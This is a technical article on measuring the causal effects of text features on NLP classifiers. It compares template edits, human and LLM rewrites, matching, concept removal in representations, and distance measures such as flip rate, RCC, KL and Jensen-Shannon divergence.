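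To make an edited pair, they filled a template with numbers, calculated the answer, and then replaced either the numbers or the template. These are their examples, in shortened form:

| Effect | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, numbers | Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends. | Ruby shares 35 candies among 5 friends. | 3 → 7 |
| Direct, numbers | A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each. | A school has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each. | 130 → 130 |
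| Total, template | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles. How many does Charles have? | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 more. How many does she have? | 17 → 29 |
| Direct, surface form | A shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts. | A ride costs 6 tickets, and 17 friends want to go. | 102 → 102 |

The whistle and shell problems both contain the numbers 23 and 6 and the word "more", but one requires subtraction and the other addition, so the operations need separate annotation.

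Stolfo and colleagues usually generated 500 pairs per template for each type of edit, or 218,500 pairs for the two-operand templates. For the largest models, they reduced this to 20 per template to save money and computing time.

New numbers usually change a product, just as they usually change a sum. Only seven other ordered pairs of whole numbers have the same product as 13 × 10, and one of them is 10 × 13. In other tasks, label-changing edits can be less common than label-preserving ones. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which edits logic problems, produces fewer label-changing edits because a new label often requires substantially different reasoning.

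### What the total effect measures here

In the 2023 version of their paper, Rozanova and colleagues wrote that they estimate the total effect of the context "without conditioning on the context monotonicity". But like Stolfo and colleagues, they used only edits that change the gold label. The total effect they report is therefore a conditional flip rate, the share of those edits that also change the prediction.

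To see how this relates to the flip rate over all edits, suppose we replace word pairs at random and a share q of the replacements changes the gold label. Let F be the flip rate over all replacements, F_change the flip rate among those that change the label, and F_keep the flip rate among those that don't. Then

F = q × F_change + (1 − q) × F_keep

F_change is the reported total effect. A perfect classifier has F_change = 1 and F_keep = 0, so its overall flip rate is q.

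F_keep differs slightly from the reported direct effect because some edits change the word relation but not the label. For example, replacing (tree, fruit tree) with (tree, pc) in the premise "There's a cat on the tree" and the hypothesis "There's a cat on the fruit tree" changes the relation from ⊒ to #, but the label is non-entailment both times. This edit belongs in neither 𝓘₁, which requires a new label, nor 𝓘₃, which requires the same relation. Similarly, some context edits change the monotonicity but not the label, because unrelated terms give non-entailment in every context.

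We can estimate how common such edits are from the test portion of NLI-XY, in which the shares of ⊑, ⊒ and # are 40.5%, 40.5% and 19.0%. In an upward context, only ⊑ gives entailment, so the label changes if exactly one of the two word pairs has the relation ⊑, which has probability 2 × 0.405 × 0.595 = 0.482. The edit belongs in neither set if one pair has ⊒ and the other #, which has probability 2 × 0.405 × 0.190 = 0.154. The figures are the same for downward contexts, where ⊑ and ⊒ swap roles. For context edits, we can assume that half the contexts are upward monotone and half downward.

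| Random edit | Label changes | Feature and label stay the same | Feature changes, label stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word pair | 48.2% (𝓘₁) | 36.4% (𝓘₃) | 15.4% (neither set) |
| New context | 40.5% (𝓘₀) | 50.0% (𝓘₂) | 9.5% (neither set) |

These shares are approximate because they ignore the grammatical restrictions on which word pairs fit which contexts. The published sets also have a different mix, in which slightly fewer edits to the word pair change the label than preserve it.

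For word-pair edits, the overall flip rate is then

F = 0.482 × TCE + 0.364 × DCE + 0.154 × H

where H is the flip rate among the edits in neither set. For roberta-large-mnli, with its total effect of 0.613 and direct effect of 0.343, this gives F = 0.42 + 0.154 × H. Nobody has reported H for this model, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so F is between 0.42 and 0.57. A perfect classifier would have an overall flip rate of 0.48, in the middle of that range. The overall rate therefore couldn't distinguish this model from a perfect one, although the model misses almost four in ten of the changes it should make and changes its answer in a third of the cases where it shouldn't. It also depends on how many label-changing edits the tester happens to include, whereas the separate rates don't.

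The edits that belong in neither set could help test the arrows M → Y and R → Y. For example, a classifier might predict entailment in every upward context and non-entailment in every downward one. It would look perfect on context edits, with a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. But if we changed the monotonicity of the context around two unrelated terms, its prediction would change every time, while the gold label would stay the same. Rozanova and colleagues' sets can still reveal this flaw, but only through the word-pair edits, where the classifier's total effect is 0.

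### Where templates fall short

Few tasks suit templates, because the tester needs a complete list of the features that determine the label and a rule for combining them. Arithmetic has such a rule, but the sentiment of a film review doesn't. NLI-XY covers only a small part of NLI, and even there the rule can be uncertain. For example, it is unclear whether "only Mark ate fruit" entails "only Mark ate strawberries", because Mark may have eaten only apples. Choi labelled 200 hypotheses by hand and disagreed with the program's labels in 25 cases. About ten of these involved words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity linguists dispute.

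Combining terms and contexts mechanically also produces odd sentences. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues give the example "I did not swim in a person", which entails "I did not swim in an Irishman". They kept such sentences because the inference is valid whether or not the sentence makes sense, but they left open whether we should expect a classifier to behave systematically on them. These sentences are a fair test of whether the classifier has learned the abstract rule, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles normal text, because their strangeness may cause wrong answers.

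Testers can filter out bad sentences, but this leaves them with fewer examples. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a set of negated questions built by rules and then checked for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the intended part of the sentence. The checks removed 17% of the 126,756 pairs. Filtering with a language model can also bias the set. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences in which one should be grammatically acceptable and the other not. If the model that checks the pairs has the same preferences as the models being tested, it will tend to keep the pairs they get right.

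A template can also change more than its designer intended. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2025, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. Language models did worse on the new versions, and the GSM-Symbolic paper concluded that their reasoning was limited. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, noticed that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in eight. Larger numbers accounted for the change in four of those. Comparing the distribution of numbers before and after the edit would have revealed the problem before anyone ran a model.

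Finally, a template's variants are only a sample of the ways to express a problem. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every wording, so their direct effect covers only those in their collection. One check is to paraphrase the templates. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems generated by code, reports a paraphrase test on 275 problems, in which scores changed by at most 0.05 for nine of eleven models. That is reassuring about the average score, but changes in individual answers could still have cancelled out.

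Even a single template usually has too many variants to test them all. One GSM-Symbolic template, about how long someone takes to peel and sauté shrimps, has blanks for the name, the food and four numbers. Most studies test a random sample of variants. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, instead searched for difficult ones, changing one blank at a time and keeping the changes that moved a model's response furthest from its responses to variants it had solved. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these variants as on randomly chosen ones. They conclude that random sampling can overstate robustness. This is true if we want to know whether any variant makes the model fail, but a random sample is the right choice for estimating the average effect over a template, which the TCE and DCE measure.

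## Estimating effects in ordinary prose

Diners praise food in too many ways for restaurant reviews to fit a template. To estimate the effect of the food on a classifier's output, a tester still needs a second version of each review in which the food is, say, worse. They can pay someone to write it, have a language model write it, or look for an existing review that comes close. They can instead leave the text alone and change the classifier's internal representation of it.

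### Paying people to rewrite the text

To build the CEBaB dataset, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowd workers to rewrite them. Each rewrite had to make the opinion of one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means that the review no longer reveals what the diner thought of that aspect. Five workers then judged the aspects of every text, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. The dataset has 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

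Because people rated both versions, we can compare the effect of an aspect on human ratings with its effect on a classifier. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the stars, using only one text from each family of rewrites so that it couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions. These are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
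|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two sets of effects are in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues call them well aligned, but BERT's response is 45% too large for service and 37% too large for ambiance.

Human rewrites are expensive, and they depend on the editor's idea of what "everything else the same" means. Many of the CEBaB edits replaced most of the original wording. Editors also have to guess what a diner would have written if the evening had gone differently, and nobody can check the guess.

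### Having a language model rewrite it

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to edit the texts. The prompt contains the text, the concept to change, its new value, and a list of the concept's confounders to keep unchanged. On CEBaB, this method's estimates were closer to the effects measured with human rewrites than those of any other method they tested.

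The tester needs a new rewrite for every text and every change, which is slow and expensive for large collections. A more serious problem is that the language model must predict what else would differ if the concept did. For example, a job applicant with a doctorate instead of a high-school diploma might also have fewer years of work experience. The prompt can name the concepts that might change, but it doesn't specify by how much.

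### Finding a similar text

The simplest estimate is the classifier's average output for reviews that describe good food minus its average output for reviews that describe bad food. But restaurants with good food often have good service too, so the difference can include the effects of both. Matching reduces this problem by comparing each review only with reviews that resemble it in other respects. For example, we would compare a review that describes good food and rude waiters with one that describes bad food and rude waiters.

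Abraham and colleagues used a simple form of matching as a baseline. They trained classifiers to recognise the four aspects, then picked a random review with the desired combination. On CEBaB, this baseline estimated the direction and size of BERT's responses better than nearly all the more elaborate methods they tested. They did not test rewriting by a language model.

Matching fails when the collection contains no close match, or when the matched texts differ in something the tester didn't label, such as price. It can also estimate the wrong effect. Suppose we want the total effect of an applicant's gender, including its effect through education. If we require the matched applicant to have the same education, we block that path and estimate something closer to a direct effect.

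Gat and colleagues combined matching with rewriting. They used a language model to write counterfactual rewrites only for training an encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. They trained the encoder to give each text and its rewrites similar numbers. To estimate an effect for a new text, they searched for existing texts with similar numbers, which was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite.

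### Removing the concept inside the model

Many text classifiers consist of an encoder, such as BERT, that turns the text into a representation, and a final layer that computes the label probabilities from that representation. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) changed the representation instead of the text.

Their running example is a sentiment classifier for political commentary. Writers choose different adjectives for different politicians, so the adjectives and the politician's identity both correlate with the sentiment. Deleting every adjective, which turns "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table", measures only the effect of those particular words. The attitude behind them may also show elsewhere in the text. Similarly, readers can usually tell who an article is about even after the politician's name is removed.

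CausaLM therefore trains a second copy of BERT to forget the concept under study while remembering a concept that might be confounded with it. Slightly simplified, the training minimises

L = L_language + L_keep − λ × L_forget

Here L_language is the error on BERT's usual training tasks, L_keep is the error in predicting the politician's political orientation, and L_forget is the error in predicting whether a hidden word is an adjective. Because L_forget is subtracted, the loss falls when the encoder makes adjectives harder to predict, and λ sets the weight of this term. A small prediction layer is trained at the same time to detect adjectives, so the encoder can't raise L_forget merely because the detector is weak. The estimated effect on one text is the sum of the absolute differences between the original and modified models' label probabilities.

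This method needs no rewritten texts, but the tester must be able to retrain the encoder and must decide which concepts the encoder should keep. It also estimates only the effect of removing a concept, such as when a review stops mentioning the food, and not the effect of changing it, such as when the review describes the food as worse. The modified encoder has its own final layer, so some of the difference in predictions may come from retraining. Abraham and colleagues suggest that staying close to the original model helps. On CEBaB, INLP, which removes the concept from the original model's representation, did better than CausaLM and tied with matching for the direction of the effects.

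INLP repeatedly trains a simple linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction in the representation that the classifier used. Feder and colleagues warn that such methods can overestimate an effect because they do nothing to preserve correlated concepts. Adversarial training, as used in CausaLM, instead leaves some of the concept behind, according to earlier work cited by Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*.

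Lemberger and Saillenfest replace a concept's value instead of erasing it. They split a representation into a part x⊥, from which no linear classifier can predict the concept, and a remainder x∥. They keep x⊥ and replace the remainder with

x∥(new) = W(z) × x⊥ + b(z)

where z is the new value of the concept, and regression on texts that have this value supplies W(z) and b(z). The new representation is therefore what we would expect for a text with the new value that is otherwise similar. The original final layer can then classify it. The method is cheap, but it assumes that the encoder stores the concept linearly, and it can't separate the concept from a confounder that always accompanies it.

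### Texts with a known causal history

We need to know the true effect to tell which method is most accurate. CEBaB treats the human rewrite as the truth. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues instead generated both versions of each text from the same explicit causal model.

Each dataset starts with equations for the concepts. In the job applications, for example, education depends on race, age and gender:

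education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

The program rounds the result and limits it to between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). The demographic groups have arbitrary number codes. For example, a Hispanic woman (race 1, gender 0) in the middle age group (age 1) with a noise term of 0.4 has an education value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If we change the gender to male (1) and keep the noise term the same, we get 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The program then recalculates everything that depends on education, including the applicant's quality rating.

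GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, turns these values into prose. It is given the concept values, a persona (a few invented facts about the writer) and a template (an outline modelled on a real text, or a list of interview questions), but not the equations. The persona and template stay the same when a concept changes. Toker and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, because with random choices, changing one concept could have produced an entirely different story. At this setting, every applicant with the same concept values would have had the same text without the persona and template.

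In one pair of applications, a digital marketer's background changes from low to medium socioeconomic status. Both versions include an anecdote about interrupting a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy, but the second adds a sentence about leading teams, which has no obvious connection with the change.

| Dataset | Text | Labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | None, verbal, physical | 1,317 |
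| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | 998 |

Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the personal statements. Some of the small effects in that dataset may be due to the writer failing to express the intended change, which left the classifier with nothing to respond to.

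Toker and colleagues tested five classifiers. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them on the data.

### Why matching beat rewriting

For each pair of texts, Toker and colleagues compared a method's estimate with the actual change in the classifier's output. Their error score, which is 0 for a perfect estimate, averages three distances that measure the difference in direction, the difference in size and the two combined.

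| Method | Violence | Disease | CV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The best method used a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the label and averaged over the three most similar texts with the new concept value. LEACE, a linear removal method, could be applied only to the disease data and the three trained classifiers. Its error there was 0.65, compared with 0.29 for the best matching method on the same classifiers.

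Rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB, but matching does better on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each dataset defines the ground truth. CEBaB uses human edits as the standard, and a language model does well there because it, like human editors, changes as little as possible. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can change others, according to equations that the rewriting model isn't given. The matched texts are generated from those equations, so they reflect these further changes.

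LIBERTy measures total effects, while CEBaB's editors changed one aspect and held the others constant. A method could estimate one kind of effect well and the other badly.

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the job applications, with Gemini-1.5-Pro as the rewriter, and the results offer some support for their explanation. Error was highest (0.59) when they told the model to keep everything else unchanged, and lowest (0.54) when they told it that related concepts might need adjusting. (They describe a different prompt as the best and used it in all other experiments, although their table gives it an error of 0.57.) But these differences are small compared with the gap between rewriting and matching.

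The disease data are harder to reconcile with the explanation. In these data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion affect another symptom, and both affect headache. Changing any other symptom changes nothing else, so a minimal edit should work well. Yet rewriting did worst on this dataset. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the candidates for matching, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. The two models may, for example, describe a "strong" fever differently. Rewriting beat every form of matching in one case, GPT-4o's classification of job applications, with an error of 0.43 against 0.50 for the best matching method.

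### Comparing a classifier with the equations

Since the equations also determine the gold label, Toker and colleagues could calculate how strongly each concept affects it. They compared this true effect with each classifier's sensitivity, the summed absolute change in its label probabilities, which can be at most 2. These are the results for four concepts in the workplace violence data:

| | Gender | Age | Race | Department |
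|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.271 | 1.154 | 0.484 | 1.232 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| T5 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.421 | 0.569 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 0.691 | 1.308 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.724 | 1.203 |

Qwen-2.5 comes closest to the true effects overall, but it may have changed its answer for the wrong nurses, because an average can match even if the individual responses don't. Its accuracy on this dataset was 73%.

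Toker and colleagues suspect that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o respond weakly to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to. The table gives only limited support for this, because Llama-3.1 responds about equally weakly to every concept, including the nurse's department, which isn't demographic, and GPT-4o's response to race is larger than the true effect.

The equations may explain GPT-4o's response to race. Moving up one step in the race code raises the department code by 0.4 before rounding, which adds 0.2 to the violence score. Race also directly lowers the score by 0.2, so the two paths cancel. A classifier that responded to the department but ignored race would miss the direct path and show too large a total effect. GPT-4o's response to the department almost exactly matches the equations.

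GPT-4o was not trained on data from these equations, and the numbers are invented, loosely based on a study of nurses in Minnesota. So if GPT-4o's gender effect is 0.594 and the equations give 1.271, the difference is not an error in the way it would be for a classifier trained on the data.

Toker and colleagues argue that a synthetic process is good enough for comparing estimation methods, because a method only has to describe how the classifier behaves, even if that behaviour doesn't suit the real world. That seems right, since the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts is real however the texts were produced. But the ranking of the methods might not carry over to human writing, because good matches are easier to find among texts built from seven or eight labelled concepts than among reviews that differ in many unlabelled ways. The equations that define the synthetic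 process are also not evidence about hiring or violence.

Even with a correct causal model, we can't always determine how strongly a classifier should respond to a feature. In the disease data, the illness causes the symptoms, so adding a fever to the text has no effect on which illness the patient has. A diagnostic classifier should still take the fever into account, because it is evidence about the illness. Toker and colleagues therefore don't report true effects for this dataset.

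### When several words carry the same label

A classifier can depend on a feature and still respond very little when we change it. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever a review contains at least one positive word. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing either "excellent" or "marvelous" with a neutral word doesn't change the output, so each word has zero effect on its own, but replacing both flips the output.

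Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this redundancy in Kindle book reviews in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. They estimated the average effect of a positive word on a sentence's sentiment, grouping sentences by the balance of positive and negative words in the rest of the sentence. The effect was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of each, and 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. Negative words showed a similar decline, from −0.493 to −0.207. We may therefore discard words that matter if we treat every word with an effect below some threshold as irrelevant.

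Cheng and colleagues propose two other measures, which they take from Pearl. The probability of necessity applies to positive texts that contain the word, and is the probability that such a text would not be positive without it. The probability of sufficiency applies to negative texts that lack the word, and is the probability that adding it would make such a text positive. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, in otherwise similar texts. If the word never makes a text more negative, their formulas simplify to

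necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Word | Rest of the sentence | p₁ | p₀ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | This movie is … | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| excellent | This movie is … and marvelous | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| overall | This movie is marvelous … | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

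Adding "marvelous" to the sentence reduces the effect of "excellent" from 0.45 to 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 would now exclude "excellent" along with "overall". The necessity of "excellent" also drops, because the sentence would probably be positive without it. But its sufficiency stays high, because adding it would still turn most of the remaining negative cases positive.

Sufficiency is harder to estimate in these cases because we divide by a small number. If we measured p₁ as 0.95 instead of 0.98 in the second row, the sufficiency would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The assumption that a word always pushes in the same direction can also fail. Cheng and colleagues consider it mild for words like "excellent", but it doesn't hold for "not", which can reverse the sentiment either way.

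Cheng and colleagues used the two measures to decide which words a classifier should rely on, and trained it accordingly. They tested three encoders on six combinations of training and test datasets. Their classifier was more accurate than a normally trained one in all 18 cases, by between 0.1 and 4.9 percentage points, and it beat every method based on average effects in 14 of them. They also changed the training objective, so the gains over normal training don't come only from the choice of which words to rely on.

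We can measure a word's necessity and sufficiency without the formulas or the assumption behind them, because we can run the classifier on every text both with and without the word. To measure necessity, we remove the word from texts that contain it and that the classifier labels positive, and count how many predictions flip. To measure sufficiency, we add the word to texts that the classifier labels negative, and count the flips again. Redundancy between concepts also calls for care. If a reviewer complains about the service, the noise and the decor, better food may not change the predicted rating, even if food strongly affects the classifier's predictions for other reviews.

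## Measuring how far the output moved

Stolfo and colleagues' definition of a causal effect does not specify how to measure the distance δ between the outputs before and after an edit, and different distance measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a classifier answering a yes-or-no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 afterwards. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Compared to What?* to show what the flip rate misses. The pair counts as 0 because the predicted answer is "yes" both times. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45, also ten points, would have counted as 1.

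Researchers also disagree about which changes count as flips. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changes names and number formats in school maths problems, counts a flip only when the model solves the original and fails on the edited version. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. This flip rate can't exceed the model's accuracy on the originals, so a model that solves 20% of them can't have a flip rate above 20%, however often its answers change.

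### Relative change in confidence

Stolfo and colleagues used a second distance alongside the flip rate. Let g be the correct answer before the edit and g′ the correct answer afterwards, and let P and P′ be the model's probabilities before and after. The relative change in confidence (RCC) is

RCC = ½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ]

The first term measures how far the model's confidence in the old answer has fallen, and the second measures how far its confidence in the new answer has risen. If the edit in our example changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", the first term is 0.10 / 0.85 = 0.12. The probability of "no" has risen from 0.05 to 0.15, so the second term is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. The RCC is their average, 1.06.

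If the correct answer is "yes" both times, the second term becomes −0.10 / 0.95 = −0.11, which almost cancels the first. The RCC is now 0.006, although the model's outputs are exactly the same as before. In general, when an edit preserves the correct answer and its probability goes from a to b, the formula simplifies to

RCC = (a − b)² / 2ab

Small changes therefore count for almost nothing under label-preserving edits but count fully under label-changing ones. This affects any comparison between a direct and a total effect.

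The RCC also becomes very large when a denominator is tiny. If the probability of the new correct answer rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, the second term is 999, even though the model still gives that answer a probability of only 1%. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which would usually turn a wrong answer into a right one, contributes only 8. A few cases of the first kind can outweigh all the others in an average over many pairs.

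Dividing by the largest possible change avoids this. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) does so to compare models that start at different levels of accuracy. A fall from 0.9 to 0 and a fall from 0.7 to 0 both count as 100%, because neither could have gone further. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as 0.10 / 0.95, or about 11%.

### Distances between whole distributions

Two other measures compare the probabilities of all the answers without asking which one is correct. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to P′ is

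KL(P‖P′) = Σ P(k) × log₂( P(k) / P′(k) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. In our example, this is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15) = 0.152 − 0.079 = 0.073. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.101, so the result depends on which text we treat as the original. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, because P′(k) can be close to zero for an answer that was probable before the edit.

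The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M = ½(P + P′):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(P′‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the JSD lies between 0 and 1. The midpoint here gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, and the JSD is ½ × (0.024 + 0.018) = 0.021. The JSD and the KL divergence can differ greatly in size. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender of patients in medical texts and asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, whether the patient was male. Compared with a harmless rewording, the swap raised the average JSD by 0.95, almost the maximum, and the average KL divergence by 19.55.

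Here are the results for our example and for the pair that crosses the decision boundary:

| Measure | "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 | "Yes" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0 | 1 |
| RCC, correct answer stays "yes" | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| RCC, correct answer changes to "no" | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence | 0.073 | 0.029 |
| JSD | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Change in log-odds of "yes" | −1.21 | −0.40 |

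The flip rate ranks the second edit higher, while both divergences rank the first edit higher because its ten-point change, near certainty, triples the probability of "no". Both rankings are valid, and the choice of measure depends on the purpose of the test. The flip rate shows how many decisions an edit would alter, but testing whether the classifier responds to the feature at all requires a measure that registers smaller shifts.

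The divergences don't reveal the direction of a change. The JSD would also be 0.021 if the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.85 to 0.95. It can't distinguish a model that becomes more confident in the right answer from one that becomes less confident in it.

### Agreement across many pairs

Mutual information (MI) and the phi coefficient need a whole set of pairs, because they measure how well the answers before the edit predict the answers after it. For yes-or-no answers, let p₁₁ be the share of pairs with "yes" both times, p₁₀ the share that go from "yes" to "no", p₀₁ the share that go from "no" to "yes", and p₀₀ the share with "no" both times. Then

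MI = Σ p_ab × log₂( p_ab / (p_a· × p_·b) )

phi = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁· p₀· p·₁ p·₀)

where a dot means that we add up both possibilities, so that p₁· is the share of "yes" answers before the edit. If every pair in a set were like our example, all the answers would be "yes" both times. MI would be 0 and phi would be 0/0, which is undefined. The next table therefore uses four invented classifiers with 100 pairs each:

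| Classifier | Yes → yes | Yes → no | No → yes | No → no | Flip rate | MI | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses every answer | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Some flips, balanced answers | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Some flips, mostly "yes" | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.004 | −0.05 |

MI is the same for a classifier that never changes its answer and one that always does, because in both cases we can predict the second answer perfectly from the first. The sign of phi distinguishes the two. For label-changing edits to a balanced set such as the sugar example, a perfect classifier would have a phi of −1.

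The last two classifiers have the same flip rate, but their MI and phi differ greatly because one of them rarely answers "no". This also happens with real models. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B decided whether patients needed resources such as laboratory tests, and it answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original texts. One edit removed the patient's gender, and another reworded the text. The flip rates under the two edits differed by one answer in 100, but phi differed by 1.00.

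### The direction of the change

If an edit can go in two opposite directions, such as from male to female and from female to male, a regression coefficient can measure a consistent push one way. Yang and colleagues code the direction as d = +1 or d = −1 and fit the equation

Δ = β × d + error

where Δ is the change in the output compared with a control. Since d is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is simply the average of d × Δ. For the output, they use log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer in question. In our example, the log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.94 to 1.73, so Δ is −1.21. If the edit changed the text from male to female, this pair would contribute −1.21 to the average.

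Like any signed average, β can be zero because opposite changes cancel, as they do for the perfect classifier in the sugar example.

Yang and colleagues tested the regression on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked two versions of the language model Qwen3 which profession each person had, then swapped all the gendered words. They expected that changing a biography from male to female would make "professor" less likely.

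| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess flip rate | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Excess JSD | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Excess KL divergence | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| β, in log-odds of "professor" | −0.52 | −0.49 |

The excess flip rate is the flip rate under the gender swap minus the flip rate under a control, here a paraphrase that changes about as many words. For the larger model, the swap changed only seven more answers per thousand than the paraphrase did. Yet β shows a clear shift of about half a log-odds unit away from "professor" when the swap makes the person female.

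The two results are compatible because the models were nearly always very confident. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so most biographies were far from the point where "professor" and "nurse" are equally likely. If the log-odds followed a normal distribution centred on that point, a shift of half a unit would move only about 1% of the biographies across it.

A shift of this size would matter for a biography near the boundary, where it would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. Elsewhere it has little practical effect, because the odds are already so lopsided (about three million to one at a log-odds of 15). It would also have little effect on a ranking of people by log-odds, since half a unit is only about 3% of the standard deviation. The regression is good evidence that the bias exists, but the flip rate is a better measure of how often it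 would change a decision.

### Which measures need probabilities

The flip rate, MI and phi require only the model's answers. The RCC, the two divergences and a regression on log-odds also require probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models don't provide. Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example. They add that next-word probabilities are not meaningful for open-ended text, where an answer can begin in many ways.

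Sometimes a tester can see only part of the distribution. When Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's interface normally showed only the five most probable next words, but the company raised the limit to 100 for their main experiments. If a correct answer dropped off the list after a label-changing edit, they replaced its unknown probability with the lowest one on the list, which gives a cautious estimate because the true probability can't be higher. For label-preserving edits, they discarded the pair if the correct answer was missing from either list. A correct answer dropping off the list suggests a large change, so discarding these pairs probably made the direct effect look smaller than it was.

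Probabilities can also be hard to use when they are available. The language model LLaMA writes numbers one digit at a time, so each output probability is for a single digit rather than a full number such as 130. Stolfo and colleagues could therefore measure only flips for LLaMA.

If a model provides no probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and recording the share of each answer. Yang and colleagues did this with ten samples per text in one of their experiments. Ten samples are too few to detect a small shift in any one text. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the expected number of "yes" answers falls from 9.5 to 8.5, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The tester can detect such a shift only by averaging over many texts.

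### When the measures disagreed about arithmetic

Stolfo and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because it tested models from 2019 to 2023, ranging from GPT-2 to LLaMA, and had them answer without writing out any steps.

The two distances gave very different results for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. When the numbers in a problem changed, the total effect measured by RCC was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. This suggests that the models responded far more strongly to changes in the correct answer than to other changes. But measured by flip rate, the two effects were nearly equal. GPT-NeoX changed its answer only 5.2 percentage points more often when the correct answer changed than when it stayed the same.

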